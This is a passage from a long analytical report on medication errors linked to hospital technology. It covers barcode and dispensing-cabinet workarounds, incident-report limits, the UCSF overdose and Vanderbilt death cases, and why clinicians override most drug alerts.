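Hospitals have been slow to achieve this. A 2025 review of interviews and observations, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still lists unusable barcodes, inflexible software and distractions among the obstacles. The nurses in the Rotterdam study still skipped most wristband scans. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on four Dutch hospitals where observers concealed the purpose of their visits and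 recorded for each dose whether the nurse used a workaround. Recording each dose makes it possible to calculate the rates that the American study could not provide.

Time pressure is another reason for skipping checks. Alshammari interviewed 14 nurses at two Saudi hospitals for *It's Not Just a System Error* (2026). Some said staff might skip checks when they were busy, and two had confused patients who were both called Ali.

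### Taking a drug before the pharmacist has seen the order

A cabinet override is a different kind of shortcut, because the manufacturer builds it in and hospitals permit it. The patient gets the drug sooner, but the pharmacist loses the chance to question the dose or the choice of drug. The nurse may also choose from the cabinet's stock without a verified order to check against. This happened in a well-known fatal case in which a nurse took a drug that paralyzes the muscles instead of a sedative, which the next section covers.

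*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 publications on automated dispensing cabinets, several of which describe overrides as unnecessarily frequent. Nurses in one Australian interview study linked workarounds, chiefly overrides, to inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet. An American emergency department's review cited poor training and confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units*, from Taiwan, reports that spoken orders are another cause, because when a doctor calls out an order during a resuscitation, a pharmacist has nothing on the computer to verify.

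Only one study in the review measured how many overrides were unnecessary. In an American emergency department, pharmacists had verified about 27% of the overridden orders by the time the nurse gave the drug, so those overrides had not benefited the patient. The researchers treated the remaining overrides as justified because the nurse gave the drug before verification. That is too generous, since a drug given quickly isn't always urgent. Counting the 27% as unnecessary may be too harsh, however, because a nurse at the cabinet can't know how soon the pharmacist will approve the order.

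Hospitals have responded in opposite ways. One emergency department took certain high-risk drugs out of its cabinets, so staff had to request them from the pharmacy, where a pharmacist had to look at the order. Another hospital reviewed its list of drugs available by override and expanded it from 80 to 106. Jung and colleagues conclude that hospitals need overrides to prevent delays, but should define when nurses may use them and regularly review override records.

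### How staff find errors that the software helped to cause

For *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 staff at three Sydney hospitals that used the same Cerner system. The staff said that clinicians on the wards found most system-related errors during routine work. Pharmacists noticed them when they reviewed a patient's drugs, and nurses when they checked an order before giving a dose.

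Nurses found this difficult because they had to infer the prescriber's intent from the screen. In the Sydney audit, for example, the software scheduled an antibiotic for the next morning by default. The nurse sees a complete, legible order and can't tell from it whether the doctor wanted to wait for a test result or never looked at the start time. On paper, an omission or a crossed-out word might have prompted a question, but software fills the gaps with plausible entries.

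The hospitals' computer teams depended on clinicians to report problems. One pharmacist on such a team said nothing in the system would alert them to these errors. The teams did look for patterns in monthly reports of pharmacists' interventions, and they sometimes found faults while testing new functions. One test showed that chemotherapy orders did not display all the information they should.

Clinicians find most of the system-related errors that anybody knows about, but these interviews do not show that they find most of the errors that occur. Kinlay and colleagues did not measure detection, and in the Sydney audit ward staff had noticed few of these errors before the auditors did. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed were nurses or pharmacists by profession, who would naturally describe their own checks. A pharmacist on the computer team at each hospital also suggested whom to invite.

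The interviews are more informative about what happens after someone reports an error. The usual response was to change the software. Doctors now get a warning if an antibiotic is due to start more than an hour later, and another if they order a second blood thinner for a patient who already takes one. The second warning was necessary because the screen did not show the patient's current drugs while the doctor was prescribing. Koppel had found the same fault in TDS more than 15 years earlier.

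Staff expected some errors to remain because the software could not be changed enough, and they expected the changes to cause others. With experience, doctors learned to avoid some mistakes but also picked up new shortcuts. Some had begun to copy a patient's drugs from a previous admission without asking what the patient was taking now.

### Whose error is it?

Arguably, many of these errors are the clinicians' own. TDS did not present 10 mg as the recommended dose, and doctors are supposed to look up drugs they don't know. About a quarter of the doctors in the survey said they had not used the screen to find a low dose in the previous three months, though some of them may not have needed to. Nurses know that a patient's barcode should be on the patient, not on the doorjamb.

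One reason to blame the design is that so many people make the same mistakes. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation when 82% of doctors read dose ranges off a stock list. The contrast between the two products in the Sydney audit is stronger evidence. Training alone also doesn't prevent these errors for long. Staff told Kinlay's team that new colleagues hadn't heard the previous year's warnings and made the same errors again.

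The hospital often deserves more blame than the doctor or the software company. It chose which doses to display, put the antibiotic reminder on paper, and bought carts that didn't fit through the door. Bates and Koppel agreed on this more than their dispute suggests. Bates wanted hospitals to keep correcting their systems after installation, and Koppel told California Healthline that the real analysis was organizational.

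A doctor who clicks the wrong entry in a crowded list is responsible for the error, even though the design may have made it likely. For prevention, finding a change that would stop the next person from making the same error matters more than assigning blame. Reprimanding one doctor would do less than showing the patient's name on every screen, which would help every doctor who uses the system. If a nurse overrides the cabinet out of habit when a verified order is minutes away, better training or a clearer rule may be enough.

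How a hospital labels an error also affects whether anyone learns of the defect. One of the Saudi nurses said that reporting an error could make her look incompetent. If a hospital records a wrong-patient order as carelessness, other doctors have a reason to correct their own without reporting them, and the computer team, which relies on those reports, has no reason to look at the patient list.

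## Incident reports and accident investigations

Most hospitals have a form for staff to report an error or near miss and briefly describe what happened. These descriptions can explain an error in a way that a count cannot, but someone first has to notice the error, think it worth reporting and find time to fill in the form.

### Orders that pharmacists wrongly approved

*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* used voluntary reports to study order verification at a large hospital in Houston. From July 2011 to June 2012, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and staff reported 92 verification errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) reported that 31 of the 50 pharmacists had at least one reported error. Judging by the rates in Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More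 Likely?* (2015), about 71 of the errors reached a patient without doing harm, 19 were near misses and two caused harm.

Voluntary reports can't establish how safe verification was, although Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that the results showed "how remarkably safe" it was. If only 1% of the Houston orders contained an error, far below the 6.2% that pharmacists in Chicago caught on paper, the Houston pharmacists would have faced about 18,900 wrong orders. Missing only 92 of them would mean a detection rate of 99.5%, whereas pharmacy staff in the Dutch test found 59% of the planted errors.

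Rates from direct observation are also much higher. Cina's observers found errors in 0.75% of the doses that pharmacists had already checked, about 150 times the Houston rate. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions at community pharmacies (1.7%), about 350 times the Houston rate. These ratios don't measure underreporting exactly, because the tasks differ. Cina's pharmacists compared a filled dose with its order, while the Houston pharmacists had to judge whether the order itself was right. Cina's observers also counted even trivial discrepancies. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

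The Houston study is more useful on workload. The reported error rate was 2.58 on shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders each, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. Pharmacy Times gives these as errors per 100 shifts, which doesn't fit the overall rate of 4.87 per 100,000 orders. Even if every pharmacist in the lowest group verified 200 orders, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts would be about 13 per 100,000 orders. The figures make sense as errors per 100,000 orders. In that case, each order was about four times as likely to lead to a reported error on the busiest shifts as on the quietest. If they are per shift, much of the increase reflects the larger number of orders.

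The evening shift had the highest error rate, and weekdays had a higher rate than weekends, so the kinds of orders and the staff on duty may have contributed as well as workload. Workload can also affect reporting. In Taiwan, *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* found that from 2012 to 2015, each extra daily prescription per pharmacist was associated with a 4% lower rate of reported dispensing errors. The researchers call this result deceptive and think busy pharmacists were not reporting their errors. From 2016 to 2018, when reporting had probably become easier, each extra prescription was associated with a rate about 1% higher. If busy pharmacists in Houston also reported less, the true effect of workload there was larger than the study found.

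In a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a third said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and most blamed the problems on having to rush.

### What staff report about new systems

Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?*, read all 485 medication incident reports from five months at a hospital in Birmingham, England. For years, the hospital had used prescribing software it had developed itself. The researchers judged that 73 of the incidents (15%) arose from the interaction between the software and its users and would not have happened without the software.

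About half of these 73 incidents involved a missing electronic signature. A nurse coming on duty would see no record that a patient had received a dose, and the colleague responsible might already have left. Some nurses assumed that the patient had missed the dose and gave it again. In other cases, the patient or a relative stopped the nurse from repeating the dose. Nurses forget to sign paper charts too, but the software made the gaps easier to see. Another eight incidents occurred because some departments still used paper. One patient had an allergic reaction to a penicillin-like antibiotic because the emergency department had noted the allergy on paper and nobody had copied it into the software.

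Nurses at the hospital recorded about 2.5 million doses in those five months, so staff reported roughly one incident for every 5,000 doses. In Rotterdam, observers found an error in about one dose in five before the hospital introduced scanning. Only five of the 485 Birmingham reports described an intercepted error (a near miss), although hospital policy required staff to report near misses.

Helsinki University Hospital replaced several older record systems with one from the American company Epic, in stages from November 2018. Lindén-Lahti, Kivivuori and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing a New Electronic Health Record System in a University Hospital*, studied severe medication errors that staff reported after the first stage. They linked 96 of the 225 errors (43%) to the new system. The paper's summary gives the number as 92, but the 96 in its results matches the percentage. "Severe" includes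 errors that could have done severe harm, and only 55 of the 96 reached a patient.

The researchers attributed 55% of the linked errors to how staff used the system, 24% to technical faults and 21% to both. Errors in the first group were not necessarily the users' fault. For example, some patients take one dose of a thyroid drug on certain days of the week and a different dose on the others. Doctors could enter this as a single order in the old system, but the new one required two linked orders. The software could not carry these over from the list of home medicines, so doctors had to create them again when a patient was admitted. Reported errors with the drug rose even though the hospital was using less of it. More training might have helped, but the design made the mistake easy. The hospital had also started using the system knowing that many problems were unsolved, and planned to fix them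 as it went along.

The study has no matching figure for the old systems, so the 43% cannot be read as an increase in severe errors. Staff may also report problems more readily when they are annoyed with new software. Doctors filed 38% of the severe reports linked to the system, but only 5% of medication error reports in general.

After the change, reports of dispensing and administration errors fell, and reports of prescribing errors rose. Scanning probably contributed to the fall, but the hospital also changed its reporting categories in 2021, and reporting of all kinds dropped during the pandemic. The rise may partly reflect prescribing errors that previously went unnoticed because nurses could give a drug regardless of what the original order said.

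The largest of these studies, *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), counted reported dispensing errors in about 127 million drug orders at a 2,202-bed hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, between 2017 and 2023. The hospital introduced dispensing cabinets, then barcode scanning, and then pharmacy drawers that unlock only when they hold the drug on the label. Reported errors fell from 6.3 per 100,000 orders at the start to 3.8, 3.5 and finally 1.4, a drop of 78%.

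Locked drawers should prevent some wrong picks, and reports of the wrong drug fell by 81%. But reports of the wrong dose fell by 82%, even though a drawer does not count tablets. Reports of the wrong strength, which a drawer should prevent, fell by only about 20%. This pattern is odd if the drawers were the main cause, and changes in what staff chose to report may explain part of it.

The severity ratings also suggest that the reports missed many errors. At least 97% of the entries in each period were in the lowest category, meaning circumstances that could have led to an error. Over seven years, only four of the 3,703 reported errors reached a patient. At the rate Cina's observers found, about 950,000 wrong items would have left this pharmacy. The technology may well have made dispensing safer, but the researchers did not observe dispensing directly, and reports alone can't show by how much.

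Incident reports are also a poor measure of the share of errors that technology causes. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, Robert Wachter, a specialist in hospital medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, cited a study of about 100,000 medication error reports that attributed 6% to technology. He thought this was probably too low. If a doctor ignores a warning after dismissing 57 others that day, the person filling in the form may not think of the software as a cause. The Sydney auditors looked for software causes in every incorrect order and found them in 42%.

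### An overdose at UCSF

Wachter's interest in these errors came partly from a case at his own hospital. In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was at UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of Septra, an antibiotic he took regularly, but a nurse gave him 38½. Wachter interviewed the staff involved and made the case the center of his book *The Digital Doctor*. UCSF (2015) published an interview about it on its website.

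The error began with an attempt to correct a small discrepancy. The resident, a doctor in training, first ordered the drug by weight, at 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. The nearest tablet contained 160 mg. Because the difference was more than 5%, the pharmacist followed hospital policy and asked her for a new order. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) explains that the order screen kept the unit from the previous order. When the resident typed 160, meaning milligrams, the software recorded 160 mg *per kilogram*. For a boy of about 38.5 kg, this came to more than 6,000 mg, or about 38.5 tablets.

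The software warned the resident that the dose was far too high, and she overrode the warning, according to ALiEM, an emergency medicine website. She had completed ten hours of training and used the same software in medical school. But O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, an excerpt from Wachter's book, describes the warnings as a constant nuisance that appeared even for ordinary doses of Tylenol. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) adds that the system did not distinguish a grave error from a slight one.

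The order then went back to the pharmacist for verification. He had just asked for 160 mg and, like the second pharmacist in the interferon case, he saw the number he expected in the new order. He also bypassed a warning and approved the order. Only he and the resident knew that the boy was supposed to get one tablet, so once both had missed the wrong unit, nobody who handled the order later could compare it with the intended dose.

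The order then went to a robot that picks tablets and seals them in barcoded packages, and the robot filled it exactly. O'Reilly's *The Robot* describes technicians gathering drugs by hand in the small pharmacy on the boy's floor. On his blog Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes the pharmacist as saying that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the machine was so accurate. Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician filling this order would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

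He may be right, but handling an implausibly large quantity of a drug doesn't always make someone stop. In another case on AHRQ PSNet, a nurse misread a correct electronic order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse collected 32 vials from three dispensing machines and needed two infusion bags to hold the dose. The patient died within minutes of the infusion.

At UCSF, the last check was a nurse with ten months' experience working on an unfamiliar ward. In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Wachter says the dose seemed large to her and she considered asking the nurse in charge, who was busy. She scanned a package instead, and the scanner showed that the dose matched the order. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program. His mother had also told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, according to Salber,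 so he had less reason to object.

The nurse had noticed the problem, but she checked it with a scanner, which could not detect the error because the order itself was wrong. Calling the pharmacist or the resident might have kept the boy from harm, because either could have recognized the mistake at once. Staff found out only when he became anxious and confused and felt numb, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He later had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

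Every step after the order screen worked as designed. The hospital's most reliable machines checked whether staff carried out the order correctly, and the only safeguards against an error in the order itself were two warnings and three people's judgment. A hard stop on extreme doses would have blocked the order before it reached the pharmacist.

### A death at Vanderbilt

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient recovering from a brain bleed, was due for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was anxious about being in the machine, so a doctor correctly ordered Versed, a sedative, and a pharmacist approved the order. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping out across the unit that day, took vecuronium from a dispensing cabinet instead. Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

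The table follows her steps, using the federal inspectors' report, her own statements and evidence from her trial.

| Step | What happened | What made the error harder to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the drug | Vaught looked for Versed on the patient's list, didn't find it, switched to override, typed "VE" and chose the first result | The cabinet listed Versed by its generic name, midazolam, and accepted a search of two letters |
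| Passing the warnings | She continued past several on-screen warnings | She said that nurses used overrides every day |
| Preparing the dose | She mixed a powder with liquid, though Versed is already a liquid, and missed the words "paralyzing agent" on the cap | She read the back of the vial for mixing instructions and did not check the name on the front |
| Giving the dose | She injected the drug without scanning it | The imaging area had no barcode scanner |
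| Watching the patient | She left, and Murphey lay unmonitored for up to half an hour | Hospital policy did not spell out how to monitor a patient after this sedative |

Murphey was unresponsive when staff found her, and she died the next day. The first person known to have read the label, another nurse, identified the error immediately. According to the inspectors' report, which the doctor's website ZDoggMD reproduces, this nurse held up the vial and asked Vaught whether it was what she had given. When Vaught said yes, the nurse told her it was vecuronium.

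A barcode scan would probably have prevented this death, though scanning did not help at UCSF. Murphey had no order for vecuronium, so the software would have reported a mismatch. A pharmacist had already reviewed the drug she was prescribed, but the override let Vaught take one he had not reviewed. The cabinet also listed a lethal drug alongside routine ones after a user typed only two letters. Requiring more letters, or keeping paralyzing drugs in a separate locked kit, would have made the mistake much less likely.

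The two sides at the trial disagreed about how far the hospital's computers were to blame. Vanderbilt had installed a new record system the month before Murphey's death. Vaught said that the cabinets had trouble communicating with it, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to avoid delays. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death. Both statements could be true, since nurses may keep using a workaround after the original reason for it has gone. Wachter advises patients to avoid hospitals that have just changed systems, because the problems can take months or years to resolve.

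The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analyzed 583 events in 2013 and 2014 in which staff had overridden a technology. More than three-quarters involved dispensing cabinets. In the most common cabinet events, staff took a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient or took the wrong drug.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

Readers of these accounts know how they end, so each missed clue looks more obvious than it was. When Wachter asked the UCSF nurse what she had been thinking as she gave the boy the tablets, she said she had thought he was a good kid for taking them all, and began to cry. That night, she had a confirmed order, a barcoded package from the pharmacy and a patient with a rare disease who might need an unusual dose.

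The same caution applies to Vaught, but it doesn't excuse everything. Reading the name on a vial is a basic part of giving a drug, and its importance is clear without knowing the outcome. Her response to the cabinet's warnings is harder to judge. Prosecutors said she ignored at least five warnings or pop-ups. How unusual that was depends on how often other Vanderbilt nurses passed the same screens when taking out the right drug, and investigators who start from a death don't collect that figure.

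Investigations also leave out cases in which the same safeguards worked. The catches that Cabri and colleagues collected included the 984-unit insulin order, which arose from a wrong unit, much as the Septra order did. A pharmacist stopped the insulin order, so it was logged rather than written up at length. The UCSF case shows how one pharmacist missed an error but not how often that happens, and a reader who knew only that case might conclude that pharmacists don't notice such errors.

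Accident investigations are better for finding weaknesses that a hospital can remove. A single case is enough to reveal that an order screen can keep the wrong unit without alerting the user, or that an imaging department has no barcode scanner.

### Does prosecution discourage reporting?

Vaught admitted her mistake to colleagues as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family, but did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although it should have. The death was first recorded as natural. Federal inspectors came only after an anonymous complaint in 2018, and prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge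 the hospital, although an investigator testified that it bore much of the responsibility.

The American Nurses Association and ISMP opposed the prosecution. They argued that if honest reports can lead to criminal charges, nurses will hide their errors and hospitals will lose the chance to correct the causes. Prosecutors replied that Vaught's conduct went far beyond an ordinary mistake and that the case did not threaten nurses in general.

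The prosecutors' argument requires that nurses can tell in advance which errors count as ordinary, which is difficult when the seriousness of a charge depends partly on whether the patient dies. A nurse who had typed the same two letters and then noticed the vial would have had to decide whether to report a near miss. But prosecutions for medication errors are rare, and fear of colleagues and managers kept staff from reporting errors long before this one. Vanderbilt kept silent before anyone had been charged, so protecting nurses from prosecution would not by itself have made the case public.

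The effect on reporting is also hard to measure. If a hospital received fewer reports after the verdict, its staff might have been hiding more errors, making fewer, or too busy to fill in forms. Since staff report such a small share of errors, even a large change in candor could be hard to distinguish from other causes of variation in the number of reports. The verdict may affect the detail in reports more than their number. A nurse who fears prosecution can still report that a patient received the wrong drug but leave out that she was distracted or didn't check the label, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

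Kentucky passed a law in 2024 that protects health workers from criminal charges over errors in care, with exceptions that include gross negligence. A similar law in Tennessee might not have helped Vaught, because the jury found gross neglect. Such a law would more clearly protect someone like the UCSF nurse, who described her reasoning to Wachter. Without her account, investigators would have known that she scanned the package and gave the tablets, but not that she had doubted the dose and then trusted the scanner.

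## Alert logs: how often drug warnings are overridden and why

The doctor and the pharmacist in the UCSF case each bypassed a warning about the overdose. Ordering software can log every warning and what the user did next. These logs show that doctors continue with most orders that set off a drug warning, and at some hospitals with nearly all of them. It is much harder to tell from a log whether the doctor read the warning and had a good reason to continue.

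### How the software decides to warn

Hospitals generally buy a commercial database that includes rules for checking allergies, interactions, duplicates and doses, and then adjust those rules. An interaction rule, for example, lists two drugs or drug classes that are risky together and gives the risk a severity level.

An allergy rule can match drugs loosely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes three kinds of allergy match at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. The closest match is to the same drug, such as penicillin ordered for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The next is to a different drug in the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy. The loosest is between drugs from different classes that the database puts in one allergen group. For example,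 ordering the diuretic furosemide sets off a warning if the patient is allergic to Bactrim, another brand of the antibiotic in the UCSF case.

Rules can also leave out facts that would show whether a warning matters. In one American health system with nine outpatient pharmacies, the duplicate rule flagged any two active prescriptions from the same class, and it counted expired prescriptions as active if nobody had formally discontinued them. A patient who had changed blood-pressure drugs a year earlier could still trigger the warning.

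These rules favor sensitivity (the share of dangerous orders that the software flags) over relevance. One likely reason is that a missing rule is easy to blame if a patient is injured by a combination the software didn't flag, while a needless warning takes a doctor a few seconds and injures no one. Clinicians also accept some false alarms. One told interviewers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that "for things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable", according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*.

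Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, concluded that switching off interaction warnings for a whole hospital was problematic, because doctors differ in what they know about drugs and wards differ in how they monitor patients. For example, a surgeon may not know about an interaction that is familiar to a kidney specialist.

### Override rates

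Three recent reviews examined how often clinicians override drug interaction warnings. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022), in *Overriding drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, found override rates from 55% to 98% in 34 studies from Asia, Europe and the United States. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an average of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found an average of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

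Neither average is a good guide to any particular hospital. In the 2024 review, chance explained almost none of the variation between studies (an I² of 100%). The reviews combine hospitals that bought different databases, displayed alerts of different severity levels and treated different patients.

Rates for other kinds of warning vary just as much. The table gives the ranges from 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020).

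| Subject of the warning | Lowest and highest override rates |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% to 95% |
| Interaction | 56% to 96% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2% to 87% |

In one of these studies, doctors overrode 94% of interaction warnings in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. Emergency doctors may have had less time to read the warnings, or they may have ordered single doses more often, and many interactions matter less with a single dose.

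A hospital's overall override rate also depends on which warnings it chooses to show. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialty hospital that sorted its warnings into three levels. Mandatory warnings stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. Overall, doctors overrode 67% of the 123,914 warnings. If the hospital had never shown the reminders, the rate would have been 44%, even if doctors had read the other warnings no more carefully.

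Repeated warnings also raise the override rate. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied primary care clinics in and around New York. For a typical clinician, nearly a third of interaction and allergy warnings repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. (The paper's summary gives a quarter, apparently because it swaps this figure with the one for other reminders.) When clinicians had overridden the first warning, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. A single sound decision to continue a drug can therefore add many overrides to the log.

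Pharmacists override warnings as well. At the nine outpatient pharmacies, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 warnings in the last three months of 2024, an average of about 1,270 each. More than a third of these warnings were about duplicate drugs, 29% were about food, and only 7% were about interactions between drugs. The median was two overrides per prescription review, but in one review a pharmacist overrode 89. The data leave out warnings that pharmacists acted on, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate.

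If doctors and pharmacists have learned from the same alert rules that warnings are usually irrelevant, a pharmacist's review is not an independent check on an order a doctor placed by overriding a warning.

### Why a 92% override rate can be good or bad

Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The software flags 90 of the dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so it classifies 90% of each group correctly. But only 90 of the 1,080 warnings, or 8.3%, are for dangerous orders, because safe orders are so much more common.

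A doctor who judged every warning correctly would override the 990 false ones and heed the other 90, for an override rate of 91.7%. A doctor who overrode 990 at random, without reading any, would have the same rate, but on average only 7 or 8 (8.3%) of the 90 warnings she heeded would concern a dangerous order.

| | Warnings heeded | Override rate | Dangerous orders stopped | Safe orders changed |
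|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every warning correctly | 90 | 91.7% | 90 | 0 |
| Heeds warnings at random | 90 | 91.7% | 7 or 8 | 82 or 83 |
| Heeds all the right warnings and some false ones | 216 | 80.0% | 90 | 126 |

The doctor in the last row has a lower override rate than the doctor in the first row but gives worse care, because she changes 126 orders that were fine. Some of those patients may get a less effective drug. A hospital that set its doctors a target override rate of 80% would encourage this.

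Override rates can also be high because doctors prescribe well. If only 20 of 10,000 orders were dangerous, and the software flagged 18 of them along with 998 safe ones, a doctor who judged every warning correctly would override 98.2% of them. The rates in published studies, even those in the high nineties, could therefore occur whether doctors read the warnings carefully or didn't read them at all.

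Hospitals can make warnings more relevant by tightening the rules that trigger them, but the system then misses more dangerous orders. Suppose stricter rules flag 60 of the 100 dangerous orders and 140 safe ones. Then 30% of warnings are right, but 40 dangerous orders go through without a warning instead of 10. The doctor who judges every warning correctly would stop 60 dangerous orders instead of 90. But the doctor who had been choosing at random might stop more than before. If the better warnings led her to read them and she heeded half of the right ones, she would stop 30 dangerous orders instead of 7 or 8.

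To find out which kind of doctor a hospital has, someone must examine the overridden orders, as the expert reviewers in the next section did.

### Allergy warnings for drugs the patient has already had

Prescribers at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy warnings they received in 2023, although these warnings should be among the easiest to get right, since the software only has to compare an order with a list. On average, they accepted about three of the 278 warnings they received each day. The warnings involved 9,111 patients, an average of 11 per patient.

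Only 9.7% of the warnings were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest came from the looser matches. More than half of all the warnings were for opioids. The most common recorded reactions behind the overridden warnings were itching, rash and nausea. Nausea is usually a side effect rather than an allergy, but the software treats it as an allergy once it is on the allergy list.

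In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the warning. Masud and colleagues found that in 52% of all cases, the patient had received it after the allergy went into the record. They suggest that hospitals could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy warnings.

The lower figure is much easier to defend. If the patient's only earlier dose came before the allergy entry, that dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose shows only that someone gave the drug. The researchers presumed the patient had tolerated it, but the patient might have had a second reaction or received the drug by mistake. Before suppressing a warning, a hospital would want to know that the patient had been well after the later dose.

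Prescribers don't seem to have sorted these warnings by risk. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of that. The rate was 98.7% for exact matches and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. If prescribers had weighed each warning, the rates should have differed more. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may be overriding most warnings automatically. Some overrides could still be right, because records of severe allergies can be wrong, as they were in six cases at the Paris hospital.

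### Warnings that malfunction

The allergy warnings in Alabama mostly followed their rules as written, but other warnings appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) defines a malfunction as any undesired output from an alert, whether it comes from faulty logic, incorrect medical content, a badly designed screen or a clash with another alert.

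Of about 1,500 different pop-up alerts that staff saw at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. These figures exclude drug interaction and allergy warnings and cover only the other messages that compete with them for staff's attention.

The most common of these alerts was a notice to doctors that nobody had verified the patient's home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and doctors share this task, and the alert appeared when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. An old diagnosis of depression could set it off, even if the patient was in the hospital for something else, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

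A rule can also start to cause trouble when nobody has changed it. In April 2023, alerts about patients whose isolation precautions didn't match their infection rose sharply. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. Around that time, the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert no longer fitted what staff were doing on the wards.

Al Wahsh and colleagues call the most frequently overridden alerts "malfunctioning", which assumes that a high override rate means something is broken. Their expert panel, though, attributed four of the eight alerts it reviewed to regulation or accreditation. Those alerts may be annoying, but outside rules require the interruption, which an engineer can't fix. The more useful finding for other hospitals is that a few alerts caused much of the overriding. A hospital might get much of the benefit of a general cleanup by correcting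 a dozen rules.

### The reasons doctors give

Many systems ask prescribers for a reason before they can override an alert. According to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the most common reasons are that the doctor will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but an entry of "will monitor" isn't evidence that anyone monitored the patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such entries gave little insight into alert fatigue.

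The menus of override reasons are part of the problem. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many of the available reasons were promises of a future step, such as a lower dose or a blood test, which the doctor had to remember to order separately. With some, the doctor left the matter to a colleague who often could not see the entry. Others were unrelated to drug interactions.

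In Alabama, the most common reason for overriding an allergy warning was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", given for 43% of overrides. Prescribers reported that the allergy information was incorrect in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, although most of the patients had received the drug before. Doctors there told researchers they often knew a false warning was coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

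Pharmacists used their menu in much the same way. At the nine outpatient pharmacies, they chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons, for 89% of overrides. They overrode 452 warnings about drug combinations that the database listed as contraindicated, meaning patients should not take the drugs together, and explained 11 of those overrides in a comment.

A written reason could help the next person who checks the order. If a doctor records that the patient has taken the same two drugs for years, the pharmacist can approve the order quickly. But at six US Veterans Affairs medical centers, prescribers rarely entered anything that would help a pharmacist judge the risk.

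### Overload, repetition or habit

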